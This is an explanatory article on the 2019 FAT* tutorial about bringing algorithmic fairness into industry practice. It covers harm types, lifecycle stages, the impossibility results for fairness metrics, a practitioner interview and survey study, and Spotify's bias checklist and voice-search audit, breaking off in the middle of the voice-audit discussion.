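# The FAT* 2019 tutorial on bringing algorithmic fairness into industry practice

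## What was the tutorial, and what did it teach?

*Challenges of incorporating algorithmic fairness into industry practice* was a 90-minute tutorial for people who build products with machine learning and for researchers who want their work to be useful to these practitioners. Henriette Cramer of Spotify, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research and Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University gave it in Atlanta on 29 January 2019. It was part of FAT*, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, known as FAccT since 2020.

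Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated systems treat or serve some groups of people worse than others, and what to do about it. Machine learning makes the question pressing because a system that learns from records of past decisions tends to repeat any unfairness in them. By 2019 the field had plenty of definitions and methods, and the tutorial dealt with why product teams had trouble using them.

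### The session

ACM FAT* announced its 2019 meeting as its second, after one in New York the year before, and invited practitioners as well as researchers. Georgia Tech's *Fairness in Machine Learning Conference Comes to Atlanta* (2019) reported more than 500 attendees, including lawyers, policymakers and people from industry. Jamie Morgenstern, a programme chair, told the university that computer scientists who discussed fairness only among themselves would "invariably get it wrong".

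In its call for proposals, ACM FAT* asked for three kinds of tutorials. Hands-on tutorials would let people try out software, implications tutorials would cover the known effects of unfair systems, and translation tutorials would carry ideas from one discipline to another. A translation tutorial might explain computer science to lawyers in a way they could use, or explain law or social science to computer scientists to guide their technical work. Speakers had to assume an interested audience of beginners.

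Cramer's group stretched the idea a little. The gap they wanted to cross lay between research and industry, and the translation went both ways. Cramer and colleagues promised practitioners an account of what other teams had tried, and promised academics a look at practical problems that research had neglected. Hanna Wallach, Hal Daumé III and Miroslav Dudík of Microsoft Research and Sravana Reddy and Jean Garcia-Gathright of Spotify organised the session with the speakers. (The call had warned that more than three presenters would probably be "too chaotic".)

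ACM FAT* scheduled the tutorial from 5:00 to 6:30 p.m., with Swati Gupta of Georgia Tech as chair. According to the slides, *Challenges of incorporating algorithmic 'fairness' into practice* (Holstein, Wallach and colleagues), Cramer had ten minutes for an introduction and Wortman Vaughan had 25 for the decisions that teams make while building a system. Holstein then had 20 minutes for the findings of an interview and survey study, soon to be published as *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019). Cramer had another 20 minutes for Spotify's own work and five for a recap. The total is 80 minutes, or 85 based on a later slide that gives Wortman Vaughan 30.

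### Cramer's opening

Research on fairness had grown and become more visible, and it had produced many calls to action. But as Cramer put it, "calls need a how". Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had written about bias in computer systems in the mid-1990s, yet more than twenty years later product teams still had no standard method to use.

Cramer described the aim as better outcomes, and fewer harmful ones, for groups of people. The obvious groups to check are those defined by race, gender and age, which the law protects. Groups defined by location, taste or subculture can matter too, and which groups a team should check depends on what it is building.

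To describe the kinds of harm a system can do, Cramer drew on work by Aaron Shapiro, Wallach and others, which Kate Crawford had presented in a 2017 keynote. A harm of allocation occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or resource from a group, and a harm of representation occurs when it reinforces a group's subordination, for example through stereotypes. Wallach gave examples of both in TWIML AI's *Fairness in Machine Learning with Hanna Wallach*, a podcast interview from early 2019. For allocation, Wallach cited an automated hiring tool that Amazon had abandoned for fear that it would reinforce existing gender imbalances at work. For representation, Wallach cited Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that searches for stereotypically Black names more often brought up advertisements that played on stereotypes about Black criminality.

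Cramer also counted poor quality of service as a harm, such as when a product works less well for some people. Wallach, who is British and has a lisp, told TWIML AI that speech recognition had frustrated her for years. One system can cause several kinds of harm at once, so a team has to specify which kind it means.

Then there are the colleagues to persuade. Cramer offered four arguments, on the view that different people respond to different ones:

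- A fairer product is a better product and serves a wider audience.
- The company has a responsibility for its social impact, and a reputation to look after.
- Law and policy may require it.
- Competitors may be ahead, or the company may want to get ahead of them.

This drew on experience at Spotify. Garcia-Gathright, Springer and Cramer (2018), in *Assessing and Addressing Algorithmic Bias*, wrote that engineering teams work to a planned roadmap, where measuring bias competes for time with everything else. Arguments based on business goals, such as better performance across markets, were more persuasive than a general appeal that bias ought to matter. This lesson comes from conversations with product teams, and nobody seems to have tested the arguments against each other. The argument about reaching a wider audience is also weakest when the group that suffers is small.

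Agreement among colleagues doesn't settle what fairness is. The slides call "bias" and "fairness" contested terms, and Cramer pointed to a tutorial from the previous year's conference in which Arvind Narayanan went through 21 definitions of fairness. The slides also state that "you don't model your way to a fair world" and that "not everything should be built". Cramer added that making good decisions at the start is easier than repairing systems later, though most people in the room would be joining organisations that already had systems running.

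### Two senses of "bias"

The tutorial used "bias" in two ways. Sometimes it meant unfair discrimination, which a team should find and remove. But in the Spotify part of the slides, every dataset and algorithmic outcome counts as "biased", because people's decisions, or their failures to decide, have influenced its characteristics. A playlist of new music, for example, is deliberately biased towards recent releases. Garcia-Gathright and colleagues had set out both senses the year before, and concluded that a team's job is to work out which characteristics fit the outcomes it wants.

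Earlier that afternoon, Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society had asked the whole community to give up this double usage. In *Engineering for Fairness*, Metcalf (2019) wanted "bias" to mean only statistical bias, a gap between a model and the world that makes the model worse at its job. Whether a model has such a gap is a technical judgement, so Metcalf wanted people to say "unfair" when they were making a judgement about values.

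The distinction between statistical bias and unfairness matters because a system can have one without the other. In one of Metcalf's scenarios, a team at a social network builds software that tags photographs of sporting events, and finds that it doesn't tag wheelchair races as "racing". The training photographs may represent the world accurately, since few races are wheelchair races, but the result is still unfair if the company values inclusion. The best remedy is probably to include a much larger share of wheelchair races in the training data than exists in the real world, which makes the system fairer by adding statistical bias.

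Cramer pointed the audience to the day's tutorial on this distinction, but the Spotify researchers still used "bias" loosely in their slides. Their sense of the word is neutral, like Metcalf's, but much wider. They hold that every dataset has some bias, even one that matches the world, which Metcalf would call unbiased.

The vocabulary a team uses might matter in the wheelchair case. Wortman Vaughan recommended checking that a data source matches the setting where people will use the system, and that each subpopulation has enough examples. Racing photographs in their natural proportions pass the first check but fail the second. A team that understood "check for bias" in Metcalf's statistical sense, and checked nothing else, would find nothing wrong.

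The two tutorials agreed on who has to decide what is fair. Metcalf imagined a recruitment product whose suggestions for management jobs are 70% men. The company could leave the results alone, make them match the gender make-up of the population, or strongly favour other candidates to make up for past unfairness. It cannot determine by measurement which option to choose, so Metcalf concluded that organisations need people and procedures to make and explain such choices.

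### Seven stages

Wortman Vaughan's part followed a machine learning system from the first idea to its use after release. For almost every stage, the slides by Holstein and colleagues list good practices and open research questions. The table gives one of each.

| Stage | Recommended practice | Open research question |
|---|---|---|
| Task definition | Refine the task, and be willing to abandon it | How should companies decide which tasks to pursue and which to avoid? |
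| Dataset construction | Ensure that subpopulations have sufficient representation | What counts as "sufficient"? |
| Model definition | Define all the model's assumptions clearly | How could the model's objective include some measure of fairness, and what are the limits of doing so? |
| Training process | None listed | None listed |
| Testing process | Check that the test data match the setting of use | Which fairness metrics are appropriate in which situations? |
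| Deployment | Keep monitoring user reports and complaints | How can a team tell a one-off error from a systemic problem? |
| Feedback | Consider prohibiting some types of interaction | None listed |

Task definition comes first because some problems can't be fixed later. Wallach, who made a related tutorial with Wortman Vaughan, told TWIML AI that a team should ask who gains and who loses power through a technology; the answer is sometimes a reason not to build it.

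Constructing a dataset involves choosing a source, collecting the data, and then cleaning and labelling it. The equipment used for collection can introduce unfairness. In 2011 the city of Boston released an app that used the movements of iPhones in cars to find potholes. iPhone owners at the time tended to be affluent and to live in certain neighbourhoods, so the city soon realised that the app was a poor way to decide which roads to repair.

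To explain what a model is, Wortman Vaughan used the price of a house:

price = w1 × bedrooms + w2 × bathrooms + w3 × floor area + noise

Each *w* is a weight, a number set during training, and the noise is the small part of the price that the other terms don't explain. Using this formula means assuming that an extra bedroom adds the same amount to the price of a cottage as to that of a mansion, and that a bathroom adds the same amount however many bedrooms there are. It also means treating any effect of neighbourhood, age and state of repair as part of the noise.

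Such an assumption can hurt one group more than another. Suppose two neighbourhoods have identical houses, which sell for $400,000 in one and $300,000 in the other. The formula has no term for neighbourhood, so it must give every house the same price. If nine in ten sales come from the more expensive neighbourhood, and training minimises the average squared error (a common choice), the model will predict $390,000. That is $10,000 too low in the more expensive neighbourhood and $90,000 too high in the cheaper one.

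A team can change the objective function, the quantity that training minimises. If it counts both neighbourhoods equally, the predicted price is $350,000 and the error is $50,000 in each, but the average error per house rises from $18,000 to $50,000. Adding a term for neighbourhood to the model would remove the error in both. So including fairness in the objective, which the slides suggest teams consider, can be a worse remedy than questioning the assumption that caused the error.

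In real systems the assumptions are harder to spot. Wallach's example was software that uses past arrests to predict where crime will happen. This approach assumes that arrests are a good proxy for crime, so it doesn't account for neighbourhoods that the police have patrolled too heavily.

Training is the step that finds the weights. Here the slides repeat the house-price formula and list no practices or questions. By this point, the choices of data, formula and objective have determined much of the outcome.

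Testing measures how well the finished model works on data it was not trained on, and for whom. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed in 2018 that commercial software for classifying gender from faces was less accurate for some groups than for others, a difference that an overall accuracy figure would not show. Even a careful test has limits, because "testing ≠ deployment": the users may differ from the people in the test data, and they may change over time.

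Feedback happens when people's use of a system starts to shape it. Some users do this deliberately and with bad intentions, which the slides treat as a separate case, but it can also happen without malice. Wallach told TWIML AI that an image search for "boy" often returns children while one for "girl" returns grown women, probably because search engines favour whatever people click on.

Wortman Vaughan marked the middle of this sequence as the part that most machine learning research covers. Wallach explained that academics usually work with standard datasets that somebody else collected years ago, so they take the data as given and focus on the model. In industry, teams often have more control over their data than over a model deep inside a larger product.

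Later evidence supports the claim. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) searched for fairness papers from 2018 to 2022 and found about 1,000, of which roughly 300 dealt with a concrete cause of unfairness at some stage of building a system. Most of the effort had gone into statistical modelling, especially ways of correcting a model, and much less into problem formulation and deployment. The authors suspect that those two stages offer fewer chances for new mathematics.

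The same paper gives some reason to doubt that a lecture on the lifecycle is enough. Thirty-seven graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, heard a 45-minute lecture on how choices at each stage can lead to harm. The lecture was much like Wortman Vaughan's part of the tutorial, but nearly twice as long. The students then spent half an hour in small groups tracing a harm in a field of their choice to its causes and proposing remedies. Black and colleagues report that many struggled. Several teams blamed "biased data" and proposed collecting more of it, an answer that is correct but gives an engineer very little to act on. This was one class with no comparison group, so it can't show how much the lecture helped.

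### Why no system satisfies every metric

The slides on testing say that a team can't satisfy all fairness metrics at once and has to make different trade-offs in different contexts. They cite a 2017 theorem by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan.

The dispute behind the theorem, retold in *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026), concerned COMPAS, software that scores defendants in US courts on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants had received a high-risk label nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate. Both ideas of fairness are reasonable, but they conflict whenever the groups reoffend at different rates.

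The proof is short. Let *p* be the fraction of a group that reoffends, *m1* the average score of those who do and *m0* the average score of those who don't, with all scores between 0 and 1. If the score is calibrated as a probability, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 reoffend, the group's average score must equal *p*:

p = p × m1 + (1 − p) × m0

Now require *m1* and *m0* to be the same in groups *a* and *b*, so that neither group's reoffenders or non-reoffenders score higher on average than the other's. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

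p_a − p_b = (p_a − p_b) × (m1 − m0)

Unless the two rates are equal, *m1* − *m0* has to be 1. Everyone who reoffends must then score 1 and everyone else 0, which is perfect prediction.

Alexandra Chouldechova showed at about the same time that a similar conflict appears with yes-or-no labels. Take two groups of 1,000 people, in which 500 and 200 reoffend. Suppose that in each group the software labels 80% of reoffenders high risk, and 80% of the people it labels high risk reoffend. In the first group, it labels 500 people high risk, including 100 of the 500 who don't reoffend. In the second, it labels 200 people high risk, including 40 of the 800 who don't reoffend. The false alarm rate is therefore 20% in the first group and 5% in the second, though nothing in the software treats the groups differently.

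People had argued about this before. Earlier on the day of the tutorial, Ben Hutchinson and Margaret Mitchell traced several of the modern definitions to research on educational and employment tests between 1966 and 1976, according to the abstract in ACM FAT*'s *Implications and Translation Tutorials*. A longer list of definitions doesn't help, because Smola and Smola proved that whenever two groups' data differ, even if the groups' rates are equal, a system can pass any finite list of criteria and still violate another.

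Wallach told TWIML AI that most "fairness metrics" are really parity metrics, which compare numbers across groups and leave out justice and due process.

The practical position is better than "no free lunch" suggests, because the theorems concern exact equality. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) shows that if a team accepts a small margin between groups, many models can meet three of the supposedly incompatible criteria together, even when the groups' rates differ moderately. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real-world datasets in which the trade-offs were often smaller than the theory suggests. The size of the trade-off depends a lot on how much the groups' rates differ. In the example above, if 450 people in the second group reoffended instead of 200, its rate of false alarms would be about 16%, compared with 20% in the first.

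## What did practitioners say they needed?

To use any of these metrics, a team has to know which groups to compare and who belongs to each, and its system has to produce results that the team can count. Many product teams lacked at least one of these things. Holstein's part of the tutorial covered what teams lacked and wanted, based on an interview and survey study by Holstein and colleagues. Holstein and colleagues knew of only one earlier study like it, in which Michael Veale and others interviewed people who used machine learning in public services such as policing. Those people were often used to thinking about fairness but new to machine learning, while people in industry tended to know machine learning but be new to thinking about fairness.

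### Interviews, an oracle and a survey

The study began with six half-hour exploratory interviews with product managers in different areas, such as machine translation and face recognition. The researchers left "fairness" undefined to hear what the managers took it to mean. If a manager reported no fairness problems, the interviewer asked whether there might be undetected ones and whether anything else about the product had come as a surprise. Some managers then realised they had relevant experiences.

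Next came 29 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, with people in a range of roles on 19 teams. All 35 interviewees together came from 25 teams at 10 major companies. (The tutorial slides by Holstein and colleagues give 25 teams for the 29 interviews alone.)

These longer interviews followed the development of a product from collecting data to fixing problems. At each stage, the interviewer asked about a real episode, such as a time the team had discovered a fairness issue, and how the team had handled it. The interviewee then imagined going back to that moment with a "magical oracle" that could answer any question, for example whether the training data or the model had caused the issue. This let people ask for help even if they thought it was impossible. For each question they came up with, the interviewer asked whether and how the team currently tried to answer it. In responding, interviewees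 often noticed how far their process was from the one they wanted.

The researchers analysed transcripts of about 25 hours of recordings using a method called affinity diagramming. They labelled points in the transcripts, grouped similar ones, and combined the groups into broader themes, so the themes came from what people said rather than from a list drawn up in advance.

An anonymous online survey then checked how common the themes were. Of the 287 people who started it, the analysis covers the 267 who completed at least one section beyond the background questions. Respondents chose from answers based on the interviews and could add comments, so the survey was better at measuring known needs than at finding new ones. Many questions went only to people whose earlier answers made them relevant, so most of the percentages describe fewer than 267 people, sometimes far fewer, which the slides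 mostly don't mention.

### Better data

Product teams tended to look at their data first, while most researchers concentrated on the model. About 65% of respondents said their teams had some control over collecting or curating data. According to one slide, 73% of those whose teams had already tried to fix a fairness problem had sought more training data.

The 73% is a share of only those respondents whose teams had tried to address an issue. They were 21% of the sample, or about 56 of 267, so the 73% amounts to about 41 people, or 15% of all respondents. The figure is good evidence that collecting data was the most common remedy among teams that had tried one, but it doesn't show that most teams were doing it.

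Collecting more data is also expensive if a team doesn't know which data to get. A machine learning engineer working on automated essay scoring explained that the model needs examples of high-scoring essays by African American students to score those students fairly. Such essays were very rare in the team's data, and the only sure way to find more was to pay people to score every essay. The engineer wanted a way to tell which schools to collect from. Only the quarter of respondents whose teams had some control over data collection rated this kind of guidance, and 60% of them (about 40 people) said it would be very or extremely useful.

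Teams also had trouble judging how much data would be enough. A product manager for image captioning (generating descriptions of pictures) called the team's approach "just hope and trial and error". A developer on the same team said first guesses were often wrong and it could take two weeks to find out.

Some interviewees weren't sure they should look for more data at all. An engineer working on gesture recognition doubted there was an ethical way to target people for data collection based on their personal characteristics, even to make the product fairer for them.

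### Which groups to check

Interviewees agreed with Cramer that the relevant groups depend on the product, whereas researchers often took them as given. A technical director who worked on general-purpose machine learning tools gave the example of software that assesses writing, where the important division might be between native and non-native speakers. Of the roughly 214 people who answered a question about this, 62% said help identifying relevant subpopulations would be very or extremely useful.

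A team can also know which group its system serves badly and still be unable to fix the problem. Customers had complained that an image captioning system recognised celebrities from some countries but routinely misidentified major celebrities from others. Adding more pictures would have required knowing what all these people looked like, and a developer pointed out that nobody on the team did. The developer would have recognised Beyoncé, for example, but not a celebrity from Taiwan.

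Several teams held meetings to imagine everything that could go wrong, and a few asked about fairness in job interviews, hoping to hire people who were good at spotting bias. Both approaches depend on what team members happen to know. Otherwise, a software engineer working on image classification said, "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". In the survey, 51% of respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often discovered serious issues only after release, despite user studies.

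Interviewees wanted to pool this knowledge across teams, for instance by sharing test data or case studies. For a product with users in a hundred countries, this seems better than relying on hiring alone, since no team can include someone from every group that might have a problem.

### Audits without individual demographic data

Most methods for a fairness audit, in which a team checks a system for gaps between groups, required each person's race, gender or other characteristics. Many teams didn't have this information, but they sometimes had coarse-grained demographic data, such as the ethnic make-up of a school or neighbourhood. A member of the essay-scoring team thought it would be great to use such data for audits, but called this "a fairly intimidating research problem".

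A made-up case shows why it is hard. Suppose a system wrongly scores 10% of essays at a school where 20% of the students are Black, and 16% at a school where 80% are. Let *b* be the error rate for Black students and *w* the rate for everyone else, and assume that each is the same at both schools:

0.8w + 0.2b = 10%

0.2w + 0.8b = 16%

The solution is *w* = 8% and *b* = 18%, a serious gap. But the second school may just set essay questions that the system handles badly. In that case, the error rate could be 16% for every student there and 10% for every student at the first school, regardless of race. The team would see the same figures in both cases, but the remedies would be quite different.

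Another workaround is to guess each person's demographics. One interviewee, who worked on recommender systems, had only names and IP addresses, which identify devices on the internet and give their rough location. The team built a "SETHtimator" (sex and ethnicity estimator), which estimated the probability that someone with a certain name in a certain region was of a given gender or ethnicity.

Wrong guesses about group membership tend to make the gap an audit is meant to find look smaller. If two groups are equally large and the estimator puts 20% of each in the wrong one, a real gap of 10 percentage points will look like a gap of 6. The result is even harder to interpret if the estimator also makes more mistakes for some kinds of people.

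Some researchers had proposed encryption that would let a company use individual demographic data only for audits. Interviewees thought that people in sensitive settings might still refuse to provide it. Other teams shared this need. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) draws on interviews with 38 practitioners and other professionals, whose situations ranged from having no personal data to being legally required to collect demographics.

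### Chatbots, search and tutoring

Most fairness metrics suited systems that make a simple decision, such as whether to grant bail or offer someone a job. Interviewees also worked on chatbots, web search and tutoring software, where the result depends on a long exchange with the user. Many of the problems in these products were harms of representation, while much of the research had measured harms of allocation. Several teams had searched the literature for a metric and found none that readily fitted their product. Of the roughly 69 survey respondents asked how accurate it was to say their team had fairness metrics, only 23%, or about 16, answered very or extremely accurate.

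A manager working on adaptive learning technology compared teaching software to a drug, in that you expect it to affect different groups differently and so test its effects on people as well as auditing the model. A product manager for a chatbot wanted to simulate conversations and find risky patterns automatically. A data scientist who worked on mentoring software similarly wanted "simulated mentees" to see whether the software's adaptations would harm some groups over time.

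In one web search case, image results for "CEO" showed mostly white men, and the team experimented with correcting this. The team then learned from user studies that many people disliked the idea of the company "manipulating" the results and considered it unethical. These users saw image search as an objective view of society, while the product manager thought there was a strong argument for showing many different types of images. A parity metric could have measured how many women appeared on the first page, but the users' objection concerned the purpose of a search engine.

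Sometimes the best fix was also outside the model. The image captioning team found that its system often labelled female doctors as nurses, and traced this to imbalances in the training data. The team replaced both labels with "healthcare professional", which made the captions less informative but prevented the mistake. The reasoning of most respondents who had tried to fix something would have favoured collecting more pictures of female doctors instead.

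### Single complaints and risky fixes

Teams often started with a single complaint, but a metric needs many cases. They had to decide whether the complaint was a one-off or a sign of a systemic fault. A product and data manager for machine translation wanted an oracle that could say "this is a severe problem" and produce a hundred more examples. This would have helped diagnose the problem and persuade enough colleagues that it was worth solving. Of the 187 people who answered, 62% said tools for finding other instances of an issue would be very or extremely useful.

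The diagnosis determines how big the repair should be. A team can deal with a one-off problem by blocking a particular output. Several teams did this routinely, even when the cause probably lay deeper, because they were afraid of breaking something else. These local fixes sometimes backfired, because censoring certain outputs could itself harm some groups of users.

Researchers usually discussed the downside of fairness as a loss of accuracy, but interviewees worried about problems that wouldn't appear in the accuracy figures. A developer on the captioning team recalled changes that improved the model's scores but made the product work worse for users in their own situations. The machine translation manager had seen releases that "regressed in serious ways" with no sign of it in the error rate.

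Better tools for foreseeing such side effects were the most popular of the items with published figures, with 71% of respondents rating them very or extremely useful. Holstein and colleagues don't state how many people answered the question. If it went only to those whose teams had tried to fix an issue, 71% would be about 40 people.

### Bias in human labellers

Several interviewees worried about the humans already involved in their systems, especially those who label the training data, even though adding a human to check the work is a common suggestion for an unfair system. The essay-scoring software was trained on essays that people had marked using a detailed rubric, and the team suspected that irrelevant factors influenced the marks.

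The team's engineer proposed rewriting an essay in the style of another group without changing what it says, slipping it in among the others, and seeing whether the score changes. The rewriting is the hard part because, if the rubric rewards standard grammar, changing the dialect changes something the scorers are supposed to mark. A lower score might then be due to the rubric rather than the scorer.

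According to the slides, 69% of the 210 respondents who answered, or about 145 people, would find tools for reducing human bias very or extremely useful. By coincidence, 69% of another group, of only 85 people, said that their teams already tried to reduce bias in labellers at least sometimes. Everyone in that group was on a team that already considered fairness when collecting or curating data.

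### Unrewarded work

Only 21% of survey respondents said their team prioritised fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", and 36% said "not at all". Most interviewees said their organisations didn't generally reward them for working on fairness, which they often did on their own initiative and in their own time.

Interviewees said that their teams looked for security risks in advance but investigated fairness mainly when a customer complained. About 168 people answered a question about whether their team had found potential fairness issues, and 49% said it had. Among the rest, 80% suspected that there might be issues they hadn't detected.

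Someone who audits a product in the evenings wants automation because their job allots no time for the work, and wants a metric partly because a number may convince a manager. A tool can help with both, but it can't make fairness part of anybody's job. Holstein and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that technical research must go together with better organisational processes, policies and education.

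### How far to trust the answers

The researchers found their interviewees through snowball sampling, in which each contact passes the invitation on to others. They emailed people they knew at more than 30 companies and also approached teams whose products the press had criticised for unfairness. The researchers note that the people who agreed may have been unusually motivated. That makes the obstacles they described more believable, since even keen people ran into them, but the interviews don't show how a typical team behaves.

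Recruiting people whose products had been criticised in the news may also have shaped the finding that many teams learned of their problems from angry customers or the news. The survey result on issues found after release suggests that recruitment wasn't the only cause. But the survey also spread through contacts and online communities, so people who cared about fairness were probably more likely to fill it in.

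Many contacts refused to be interviewed. Some feared that the name of their company or team would leak to the press, some worried about revealing trade secrets, and some distrusted researchers who had made their names by criticising products from outside. The interviewers promised to keep identities secret and to let people review their quotations before publication. We can't know what those who refused would have said, though the teams with the most to hide had the most reason to refuse.

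Although there were 35 interviews, many of the most vivid examples came from three members of the image captioning team and six members of the essay-scoring team, partly because the authors quoted people only with their explicit permission. Essay scoring and image captioning have their own problems, and a team that works on credit or advertising might have listed different needs.

I would put the least weight on the ratings of tools. It is easy to call an imaginary tool very useful, and respondents liked nearly everything, with the published shares of favorable ratings mostly between 52% and 71%. The samples were small and the percentages are based on different numbers of respondents, so they can't establish which tool people needed most, let alone which would work.

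Watching people use real tools is a better test. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), 11 practitioners built a model for allocating educational resources and talked through their use of fairness toolkits. Deng, Balayn and colleagues report in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) that some tried to remove bias simply by deleting or ignoring the column for sex. This often fails, because a model can get much the same information from other columns. Controlled experiments would be better still, but Deng and colleagues found only two among 161 studies of industry practice.

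## What did the Spotify case show?

Spotify's researchers had been trying to provide some of the help that Holstein's interviewees wanted. They had written a checklist, built dashboards and audited a voice interface in detail. Cramer presented this work in the second half of the tutorial as "one very specific effort & domain". Cramer, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues described the checklist and dashboards in *Translation, Tracks and Data* (2019), a case study for a conference on human-computer interaction.

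### The checklist

The team wanted product teams to use the research on bias without having to read it. It condensed published taxonomies of bias in social media and on the web, question lists for documenting datasets and models, and Crawford's account of harms. Garcia-Gathright and colleagues sorted the material by three entry points for bias in a product: data, algorithmic and team decisions, and outcomes.

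The questions were simple. One question under data was "Who would not participate in this product?" This matters for a playlist that learns from what people skip, because it gets no such data from people who never open it. Under algorithm and team, team members had to consider whether they had the knowledge and experience to recognise even an obvious problem. Under outcomes, they had to say which listeners the product would serve very well, which it would serve badly, and which of these differences they intended. The team then noted how each kind of bias might affect the product, how urgent it was and what they could do about it.

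The version in the slides by Holstein and colleagues still lists nine kinds of data bias, compared with two items for algorithm and team. Cramer's advice from the experience was to "simplify, and simplify some more".

The checklist worked better for teaching than for daily use. Anyone who works through it carefully will find many possible biases and then has to decide which to address first. According to Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, that decision depends on the level of harm, how widespread the bias is, the priorities of the business, and whether biases make each other worse. A general framework doesn't include this information. For example, the checklist prompts a team to consider whether people behave differently when they use voice, but it doesn't help them decide whether misheard song titles matter more than a genre missing from a playlist.

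A team may also find a problem in data or a model that someone else owns. According to the slides, ownership is just as important as the questions, because someone has to be able to fix the problem.

Spotify's teams faced another difficulty with repairs. Many software teams release the smallest useful version of a product and then improve it, so Garcia-Gathright and colleagues recommended proposing fairness work the same way, perhaps starting with a narrow use or an imperfect measurement. They warned that a company might then accept the first version as final.

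### Reading the dashboards

The dashboards were meant to show how results differed between groups. For artists, the divisions included gender, popularity, genre and locality. For listeners, they included taste, subculture, age and whether the person lived in a new market. Building the data pipelines centrally would save each team from having to build its own, though Cramer said this took a lot of hidden work.

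A gap on a dashboard isn't necessarily unfair. The new-music playlist, for example, deliberately favours recent songs. If it keeps leaving out certain genres, that is arguably unfair, but deciding whether it is takes knowledge of the music and the product. Some genres should even appear less often at certain times. Cramer's example was acoustic music, which listeners want more at some times of year than others.

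Success is also hard to compare across genres. Jazz listeners play both jazz and other playlists for longer than average. If a team judges playlists by listening time, a jazz playlist may look better than a pop playlist simply because of who listens to it. Short-term figures can also mislead, since being recommended once is worth much less to an artist than gaining a lifelong fan.

Then the team needs a baseline. Suppose women perform 25% of the tracks that a service recommends. That is too low compared with their share of the population, but it is higher than their share of the tracks that listeners ask for by name if that share is only 20%. Cramer pointed out that the music industry itself isn't balanced and suggested explicit requests as one possible baseline. The weakness of this baseline is that past recommendations influence what people ask for, so a service could use habits it helped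 to create as evidence that it is fair.

Missing data can affect the result even more. Suppose a service recommends 1,000 artists and knows the gender of 600, of whom 180 are women. The dashboard would show 30%, but the true share could be anywhere from 18%, if none of the other 400 are women, to 58%, if all of them are. Cramer warned that gaps in the data are related to popularity, so a team can't assume that the unknown artists resemble the known ones. The remedy in the slides is to show the missing data alongside the result.

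Locality is harder still, because people can disagree about the right label even when they have all the facts. A singer might be born in one country, live in another and have most of their listeners in a third. The slides raise the question of whether a company should let artists identify themselves, adapt its categories to each country, or not collect the information.

Later research on the streaming service Deezer suggests that Cramer was right to worry about such measurements. *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* (2024) examined two recommender systems using data on users in France, Germany and Brazil. Training a system on data from only one country could change the size of its measured bias, or even switch it from favouring local music to disfavouring it, or the reverse. The number of recommended tracks also affected the result. The researchers called for more comprehensive and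 reliable labels of what counts as local.

For judgements like these, Spotify relied partly on people outside the engineering teams, including music editors, data curators and employee resource groups.

### Songs that are hard to ask for

Voice was a good subject for an audit because a request often has a right answer. If a listener asks for a song by name and the system plays a different one, it has failed, whereas no one can say exactly how much jazz a playlist should contain. Failures also matter more with voice because the interface usually gives only one result, while a listener using a screen can look through ten.

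In *Play PRBLMS* (2018), Springer and Cramer studied an experimental voice interface for Spotify that thousands of people were using. It sent each spoken request to another company's speech recogniser, which the researchers couldn't change, and searched Spotify's catalogue for the resulting text. If a user asked for "Sk8er Boi", the recogniser would probably transcribe it as "skater boy", and the search would miss the song.

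First, one researcher asked by voice for each of the 200 most popular tracks in the United States in a week of summer 2017. About 7% were hard to find, and he could reach some of these only by spelling out the whole title or deliberately mispronouncing it. He was a man from the US who spoke Standard American English, so people with other accents might have had trouble with different tracks. Checking millions of tracks this way would also have been impossible.

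The larger test relied on a comparison with phones and computers. If people play a song a lot but rarely find it by voice, they may be having trouble asking for it. For each track, Springer and Cramer calculated

voice findability = log(total streams / voice finds)

A voice find is one instance of someone reaching the track through the voice interface. Despite the name, a high findability score means the track is *hard* to find. A few tracks have enormous ratios, so the score uses a logarithm to compress the range. The researchers flagged tracks that scored more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean.

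Suppose the average score is 2, using logarithms to base 10, and the standard deviation is 0.4. An average track then has 100 streams for every voice find, and the cut-off is

2 + 1.645 × 0.4 = 2.658

which is about 455 streams per find. A song with a million streams and 8,000 voice finds has 125 streams per find and a score of about 2.1, so it passes. Another song with a million streams but only 1,000 voice finds has a score of 3 and gets flagged.

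On a bell curve, 5% of values lie above this cut-off. The method would therefore flag about 5% of tracks even if the interface handled all of them equally well, so the number of flagged tracks doesn't measure how common the problem is. Springer and Cramer chose a low threshold because checking a track unnecessarily took little effort, while missing one with a real problem could leave it inaccessible.

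They applied the method to the 5,000 most streamed tracks over four weeks and compared the genres of all these tracks with those of the flagged tracks that had English titles.

| Genre | Share of the top 5,000 | Share of flagged tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Hip-hop | 36% | 58% |
| Pop | 32% | 18% |
| Classic and modern rock | 12% | 2% |
| Country | 9% | 12% |

By these figures, hip-hop tracks were nearly three times as likely as pop tracks to be flagged. The comparison is imperfect because only the flagged group excluded titles in other languages. The significance test adds little support, because the reported chi-squared value of 1,421 for 2,075 tracks is much too large to fit these percentages.

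Springer and Cramer sorted the causes of trouble into 12 categories, several of which involve dialect or inventive spelling in titles or artists' names. When a listener asked for Future's "You Da Baddest", the recogniser tended to turn the dialect into standard English. It wrote "ooh" both for Young M.A.'s "OOOUUU" and for part of a quite different title by Lil Pump. Adding words to the recogniser's vocabulary would have solved only five of the 12 categories. It wouldn't help with the artist Knowmadic, for instance, whose name sounds just like that of another artist, Nomadic.

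### Different tastes, or a faulty interface?

The genre gap may also arise because voice users differ in age from other listeners, or use voice in situations where they want different music. If they ask for hip-hop less often, hip-hop tracks will have fewer voice finds for the same number of streams, and the method will flag those tracks even if the interface understands every request.

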